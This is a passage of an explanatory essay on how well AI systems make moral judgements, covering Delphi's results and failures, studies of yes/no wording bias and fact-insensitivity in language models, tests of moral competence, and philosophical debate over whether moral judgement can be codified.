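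On examples held back from training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' verdicts 92.8% of the time. The later journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4, neither of which had been trained on this collection. The gap partly reflects familiarity with the collection's conventions, since GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when it was given some examples. Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training data, about 1,700 judgements, so the underlying language model seems to have needed little extra training to handle most everyday cases.

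Delphi could also handle added context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of this kind. The added context always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, but the size of the change matched in only 74.5% of cases.

### Wordings that reversed the verdict

The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and some of the answers were absurd. Delphi labeled genocide wrong but "performing genocide if it creates jobs" okay. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* recounts that it labeled torturing a cat in secret cruel, but labeled doing so "if others don't see it" okay. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay,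 and $15 billion wasteful.

Delphi could reach 92.8% accuracy and still give these answers because the held-back examples came from the same collections as the training data. Crowdworkers had described ordinary life, while many visitors were trying to make the program fail. According to the journal article, trade-offs such as genocide for the greater good were under-represented in the data. Creating jobs makes most acts sound better, so a network could learn to soften its verdict whenever the phrase appears. That would be a shortcut, like relying on the hospital markers on the X-rays, but nobody has shown that Delphi learned it.

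The researchers also checked for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them (about 105), most often when they were about poor or homeless people. Changing "have" to "should have" reduced this to 0.2% (about 16). The first wording can also be read as a description of the world, so some of the 105 disagreements may not have been moral errors.

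To repair Delphi, Jiang and colleagues collected new judgements on queries it had got wrong and retrained it. Disagreement with the original statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid that splits a sentence into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good", and combines Delphi's verdict on each part with verdicts based on ten written principles, including "do not kill". Because these verdicts can conflict, the program looks for the combination that breaks the fewest logical constraints. This helps with genocide, which a principle covers, but would help less with the Christmas presents, because a ban on killing has no bearing on how much to spend on toys.

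### Predicting opinions and reasoning about them

Talat and colleagues (2021) objected to the whole approach in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, arguing that a system that averages opinions is not reasoning about morality. Delphi learns how likely each judgement is for a given situation. If 60 of 100 people would call an act acceptable, the most likely verdict is "it's okay", which leaves out the other 40 opinions and everyone's reasons.

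They also pointed out that many of Delphi's verdicts are not moral ones. One verdict was that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is bad, which is medical advice. Another was that Mormons should not drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Training a model on all of these together does not teach it to separate what is unhealthy or forbidden from what is wrong.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes people's moral judgements, and that they do not claim it finds moral truth. Their method follows the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for common patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later added that principles must also correct those judgements, and the researchers agree that Delphi lacks this second step. Their reply is reasonable for a research tool, but a visitor who read "it's wrong" on the website could easily take it as a ruling.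 The institute added a disclaimer within days.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives a qualified defence of using crowds, based on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of judging a question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Opinions about easy cases could therefore train a reliable model, much as labelled pictures do. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. People who grew up with the same prejudice also don't make independent errors, so asking more of them does not help. The theorem therefore supports using crowds for questions on which most people already judge well, where advice is least needed.

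### One dilemma in two wordings

General-purpose models have replaced systems like Delphi as a source of moral advice. Researchers can test whether these models are consistent without deciding which verdict is right. For example, a model might be asked whether an accountant who has discovered fraud at her firm should report it or keep quiet.

| Question | "Yes" means | "No" means |
|---|---|---|
| Do you report the fraud? | Report | Keep quiet |
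| Do you keep quiet about the fraud? | Keep quiet | Report |

A consistent agent must answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, whatever its moral views. An undecided agent might answer at random, and would then favour reporting half the time under either wording. The test is therefore whether the same share of answers favours reporting for both questions.

Suppose a model answers "yes" 20% of the time to "must she report it?" and 30% of the time to "must she keep quiet?" It favours reporting in 20% of its answers to the first question and 70% of its answers to the second. The average, 45%, suggests that it leans slightly towards keeping quiet, and the 50-point gap measures its bias towards answering "no". This method works only if the questions leave no third option. Someone who thinks either course is permissible can honestly answer "no" to both.

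Cheung, Maier and Lieder found in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024) that most of the models they tested were biased towards answering "no", so the models' advice could flip depending on how a question was worded. The 474 people in the same study did not show this bias. A further study with 491 people found the same difference between models and people on everyday problems adapted from Reddit.

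The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that this held whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. The four models in the first study, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, answered 13 moral dilemmas, including ones on assisted suicide and whistleblowing. They were more altruistic than people on nine other problems that set self-interest against the common good.

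A preference for inaction can be defensible, since an adviser who knows only a few sentences about a case has some reason to recommend the option that changes least. But keeping quiet about a fraud can also do great harm. The bias towards "no" is harder to defend, because no moral theory makes the right choice depend on whether the question is worded with "report" or "keep quiet".

The biases probably came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the chatbot version, but not in a version without that training or in one that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's answers, which developers commonly use in this training, are not enough to detect such biases. Each person typically rates an answer to one wording, so they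 would not notice if it contradicted the answer to the other wording.

### What newer models do

The models in that study are now old, but the problem persists. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten leading models with various reasoning settings on 20 dilemmas, using a total of about 1.35 million questions. Every model showed at least one bias caused by the form of the question.

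Huang's measure of the bias runs from −1, for a model that always answers "no", to 1, for one that always answers "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, though from fewer complete sets of answers than planned. Huang also reversed the order of the two answers, and could then divide the score into −0.70 for a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 for a preference for whichever answer came last. The score is therefore very weak evidence of Sonnet's views on the dilemmas.

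GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning scored only −0.08, which looks almost perfect. But a yes/no question can't separate a tendency to affirm what the question proposes from a tendency to favour or avoid the word "yes". To separate them, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied which letter meant what. Luna then showed a pull of 0.42 towards affirming the proposal, whether the question asked if it approved of an act or opposed it. The pull also appeared with other pairs of labels. Luna may have scored near zero on the yes/no questions because it also avoided the word "yes", and the two tendencies cancelled out.

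The direction of the bias varies between models, so a correction designed for one could make another worse. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for the human tendency to agree with survey questions and found that models of the time leaned towards "no", whether "no" signalled agreement or disagreement. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) changed models' answers just by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

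Huang also found evidence that a model's lean on a dilemma can be fairly steady even when its yes/no answers are not. The models rated how acceptable each course of action was on numerical scales that varied in wording and direction. On a range from −1 to 1, a model's position on a dilemma typically varied by only about 0.14 between these forms. This counts against the view that the models have no consistent moral dispositions at all. It also means that the results of many published tests using one yes/no question per dilemma may reflect how the question was asked as much as the model's dispositions.

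Reasoning before answering changed the biases but did not reliably remove them. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at maximum reasoning but several larger ones without reasoning. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones.

### The surgeon who is the boy's father

Besides staying consistent under rewording, a verdict should change when a relevant fact changes, even if the rest of the story sounds familiar. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* with altered versions of well-known puzzles and dilemmas.

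In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Soffer and colleagues changed the riddle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. In a standard dilemma from medical ethics, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. When the researchers changed the story so that the parents had agreed to the transfusion, many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

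The researchers put each question to seven models ten times. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2025), they describe models reverting to "responses rooted in familiar associations". The errors resemble those on arithmetic problems with an irrelevant clause added, except that here the models ignored a fact that settled the question. The researchers chose the puzzles to expose this weakness, so the results don't give an error rate for medical ethics in general. *Like Humans, AI Can Jump to Conclusions*, a press release from Mount Sinai's medical school, where some of the researchers work, compares the errors to the fast, intuitive thinking that Daniel Kahneman described in people.

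It is unclear whether the best models of late 2026 still fail these cases. Their results on the puzzle games and on easy questions suggest that they would make fewer such errors, but not necessarily none. Retesting them on the 2025 puzzles would provide limited evidence, because developers may have trained newer models on the altered versions since their publication. A better test would use new alterations of other familiar cases and include a control group of people reading the same texts, since some people would also skim and miss the changed sentence.

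### Advice that people rate highly

These failures have to be weighed against evidence that people rate models' moral advice highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) used dilemmas that readers had sent to "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. In another part of the study, they preferred a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements to those of ordinary Americans.

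This is evidence that the models can write clear, considerate answers to the kinds of problems people really have. Many of these problems call for noticing whose interests are at stake and suggesting a tactful next step, and a model that does this can be useful even if its answers to yes/no questions are inconsistent. The comparison was also a demanding one, since Appiah is a leading moral philosopher.

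But raters could judge only the answers they saw. Suppose 500 people ask a model whether to report a fraud, 500 others ask whether to keep quiet about it, and the model writes a thoughtful "no" to all of them. It has then advised half of them to keep quiet and half to report, yet each answer might earn a high rating. Raters who agreed with a verdict might also rate weak reasons for it too generously. Maier, discussing the comparison with an ethicist, told Dolan that a compelling answer is not necessarily sound.

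Other results are less favourable to the models. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral choices, written by people and by two early GPT models, and guessed which was which. They were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and they showed no overall preference for either source. The models were far weaker than those of 2026, so the result is little evidence of how people would respond to current advice. But even these weak models could write passable justifications, so a plausible justification is poor evidence of how a model reached its verdict.

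### Right answers and right reasons

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, Nature, 2026) separates moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it produces them because of the considerations that matter morally.

The blood transfusion case can illustrate the difference. Suppose doctors vary two facts, whether the parents agree and whether the child will die without the transfusion. In a simplified version of medical ethics, the right advice would be:

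| | Child will die without it | Transfusion is optional |
|---|---|---|
| Parents refuse | Seek authority to override them | Respect their refusal |
| Parents agree | Give the transfusion | Give it if the benefits outweigh the risks |

A model that recommends an override whenever a story mentions religious parents and a transfusion will be right in the top left case and wrong in the other three. It would still get full marks on a test that contained only the usual story. A competent model's advice would depend on the two facts in all four cases, and would not change if the story gave the family a different name or the hospital a different colour.

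Haas and colleagues think competence is worth testing partly because it predicts behaviour. They write that showing competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale" (quoted by UAB, co-author Joshua May's university). Developers can't test every situation a model will meet. Unlike a high score on old cases, knowing that the model's advice depends on consent and danger gives them some basis for predicting what it will do in a new hospital.

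In the same paper, Haas and colleagues give three reasons why such testing is hard. Models may imitate moral reasoning found in their training data. Many considerations, moral and otherwise, bear on a decision at once, so a tester can seldom change just one. People in different cultures also disagree about the right answer, while companies sell the same model everywhere. Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests, designed to make a model fail, and confirmatory tests, designed to find signs of competence.

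Some tests already assess a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected about 1,000 moral scenarios and had experts list what good reasoning about each should include or avoid. For a question about moving a parent into a care home, good reasoning might include considering the parent's own wishes and the strain on the family, and avoid advising the user to deceive the parent. Two answers with opposite conclusions can both score well. Chiu and colleagues found that models' scores in mathematics and coding did not predict their scores on MoReBench, and that larger models were not reliably better.

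This improves on counting verdicts, but a model could learn to mention everything on the list without any of it affecting its conclusion. The reasoning a model writes out doesn't always match what caused its answer. Testers therefore need to combine the two methods, by changing a consideration described as decisive in the model's reasoning and checking whether the verdict changes too.

A test can also make the task too easy by pointing out what matters. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, worry that evaluations mostly check whether models match people's verdicts on prepared cases. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard cases, the models generally did better than ordinary people, for instance at identifying the morally relevant facts. The researchers then wrote new cases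 that mixed those facts with irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people. Real situations are more like the new cases, because people have to work out for themselves which facts matter, and this is a large part of judgement.

### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Some philosophers think that no machine could close this gap, because nobody can state what good judgement consists of. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares acting well to medicine and navigation, where general instructions are not enough and the person has to consider what the occasion requires. He also says that laws must be general, so they will sometimes be wrong for a case the lawmaker did not foresee. A good judge then corrects the law to fit the case, which Aristotle compares to the way builders on Lesbos used a flexible lead ruler that bent to the shape of the stone.

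John McDowell developed this in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argued that however carefully people write down their moral outlook as rules, there will be cases where applying the rules mechanically strikes them as wrong. The soldiers who let the girl with goats go faced such a case. McDowell also borrowed an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add two and writes 996, 998, 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, thinking that he is doing the same as before. His earlier answers fit both his rule and the teacher's. On McDowell's reading, 1002 is the right continuation because humans share a way of going on, which no further written rule can replace.

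In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy argued that a fact which counts in favour of one act can count against another. Giving people pleasure is usually a reason to do something. But if a crowd would enjoy watching an execution, its pleasure is a reason not to hold the execution in public. A principle that gives pleasure a fixed positive weight will get such cases wrong.

A critic can reply with a longer principle, for example that pleasure counts in favour unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering. Dancy would answer that further exceptions will turn up. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a deeper problem for Dancy in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Children learn to use words like "right" and "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They could not do this unless the examples shared a pattern that a learner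 could pick up, even if nobody can put it into words.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They reasoned that if nobody can codify moral judgement, nobody can program it, so a weapon that runs on programmed rules can't match a person's moral judgement.

### Learned systems don't follow written rules

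Delphi is a direct challenge to that reasoning, because nobody gave the original version a rule about bears or children. Jiang and colleagues trained it on examples partly because they considered hand-written rules brittle. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that people's moral judgements follow a learnable pattern, a network could learn it without anyone stating it.

A defender of Purves and colleagues could answer that a trained network is still a code, because its 11 billion parameters define a function that a computer applies mechanically. This uses "code" in a much wider sense than Aristotle or McDowell had in mind. They denied that people could write down rules that someone without good judgement could apply correctly, and 11 billion numbers are not such a set of rules. If the argument ruled out every physical process that turns situations into verdicts, it would also rule out human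 brains, unless brains do something that no physical process can.

The argument from uncodifiability therefore doesn't show that machines can't judge well. But McDowell's pupil illustrates a real problem with learning from examples. Training data fit many possible functions, as research on underspecification has shown for ordinary classifiers. Delphi agreed with its users about most acts but disagreed about genocide that creates jobs, much as the pupil continues the series as expected up to 1000 and then writes 1004. Machines don't share the upbringing and needs that lead people to continue in similar ways, so developers can't assume that a machine will agree with people about new cases and have to test whether it does.

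Purves and colleagues made a second argument, which does not depend on rules. Their example is a soldier who enlists because he hates the enemy's ethnic group, but who follows every order and law. Many people would object to sending him to war even if he behaved exactly like his comrades, because he kills for the wrong reasons. They argued that a machine can't act for moral reasons, so sending one to kill is also objectionable, however accurate it is.

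The comparison is imperfect because the soldier has bad reasons, while the machine, like a guided missile, may have none. Some of the unease about him may also be practical, since a hateful soldier might commit a crime when nobody is watching. Haas and colleagues have the same worry about models that give the right answers for the wrong reasons, and better evidence about a model's behaviour could reduce it. But no test of a machine will satisfy someone who would object to the soldier even if his good conduct were guaranteed.

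### People are inconsistent too

Human judgement is also less orderly than these arguments tend to assume. *A moral Turing test* notes that people are much readier to save five others from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person than by pushing one person in front of it. Many philosophers see a moral difference between the two, so this preference alone is not a contradiction.

The order in which people hear the cases affects their verdicts, even though it can't make a moral difference. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that professional philosophers were as prone to this as other people, and that specialists in ethics did no better. People's explanations of their verdicts are not always reliable either. In a Swedish experiment from the same year, Lars Hall and colleagues secretly reversed some of the answers people had just given on a moral survey. More than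 half accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many then argued for the opposite of their original view.

People don't always know the reasons for their own verdicts, so it would be unfair to fault only models for giving doubtful explanations. But when Cheung and colleagues gave people and models the same dilemmas in opposite wordings, the people were much more consistent. Huang did not test people with the crossed forms, so it is unknown how the best models of late 2026 compare with people on that test.

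Human advisers don't all share the same biases, but a popular model repeats its error for everyone who words a question the same way.

### Asking a second time

The simplest protection is to ask a question in both wordings and accept the advice only if the answers agree. The imaginary model above chose reporting 20% of the time under one wording and 70% under the other, so both answers would favour reporting in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of cases and keeping quiet in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%. They would conflict in the other 62%, so the accountant would usually learn not to rely on the model's verdict. If a model chose reporting 95% of the time under both wordings, its answers would conflict less than 10% of the time.

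This check takes only one extra question, but Luna would probably pass it, since its bias hardly showed in yes/no answers. Huang found it better to let the models state their decisions in free text, with no set answers to choose from. A separate model then recorded which course each text favoured. Recording models from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the texts that both scored, and the decisions mostly matched the models' numerical ratings. A person who wants advice can apply this method by describing the situation and both options, then asking for a decision with reasons instead of a "yes" or "no".

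Letting a model answer in free text removes bias caused by the question's form, but it can't correct a verdict that is wrong in every form. A model that overlooks the parents' consent might recommend overriding them whether it answers in an essay or in one word. To catch that error, someone has to change the facts and check whether the advice changes. A hospital ethics committee could do this for transfusions, because its members already know that consent and danger matter. In a case unlike any they have seen, they would first have to work out which facts to change.
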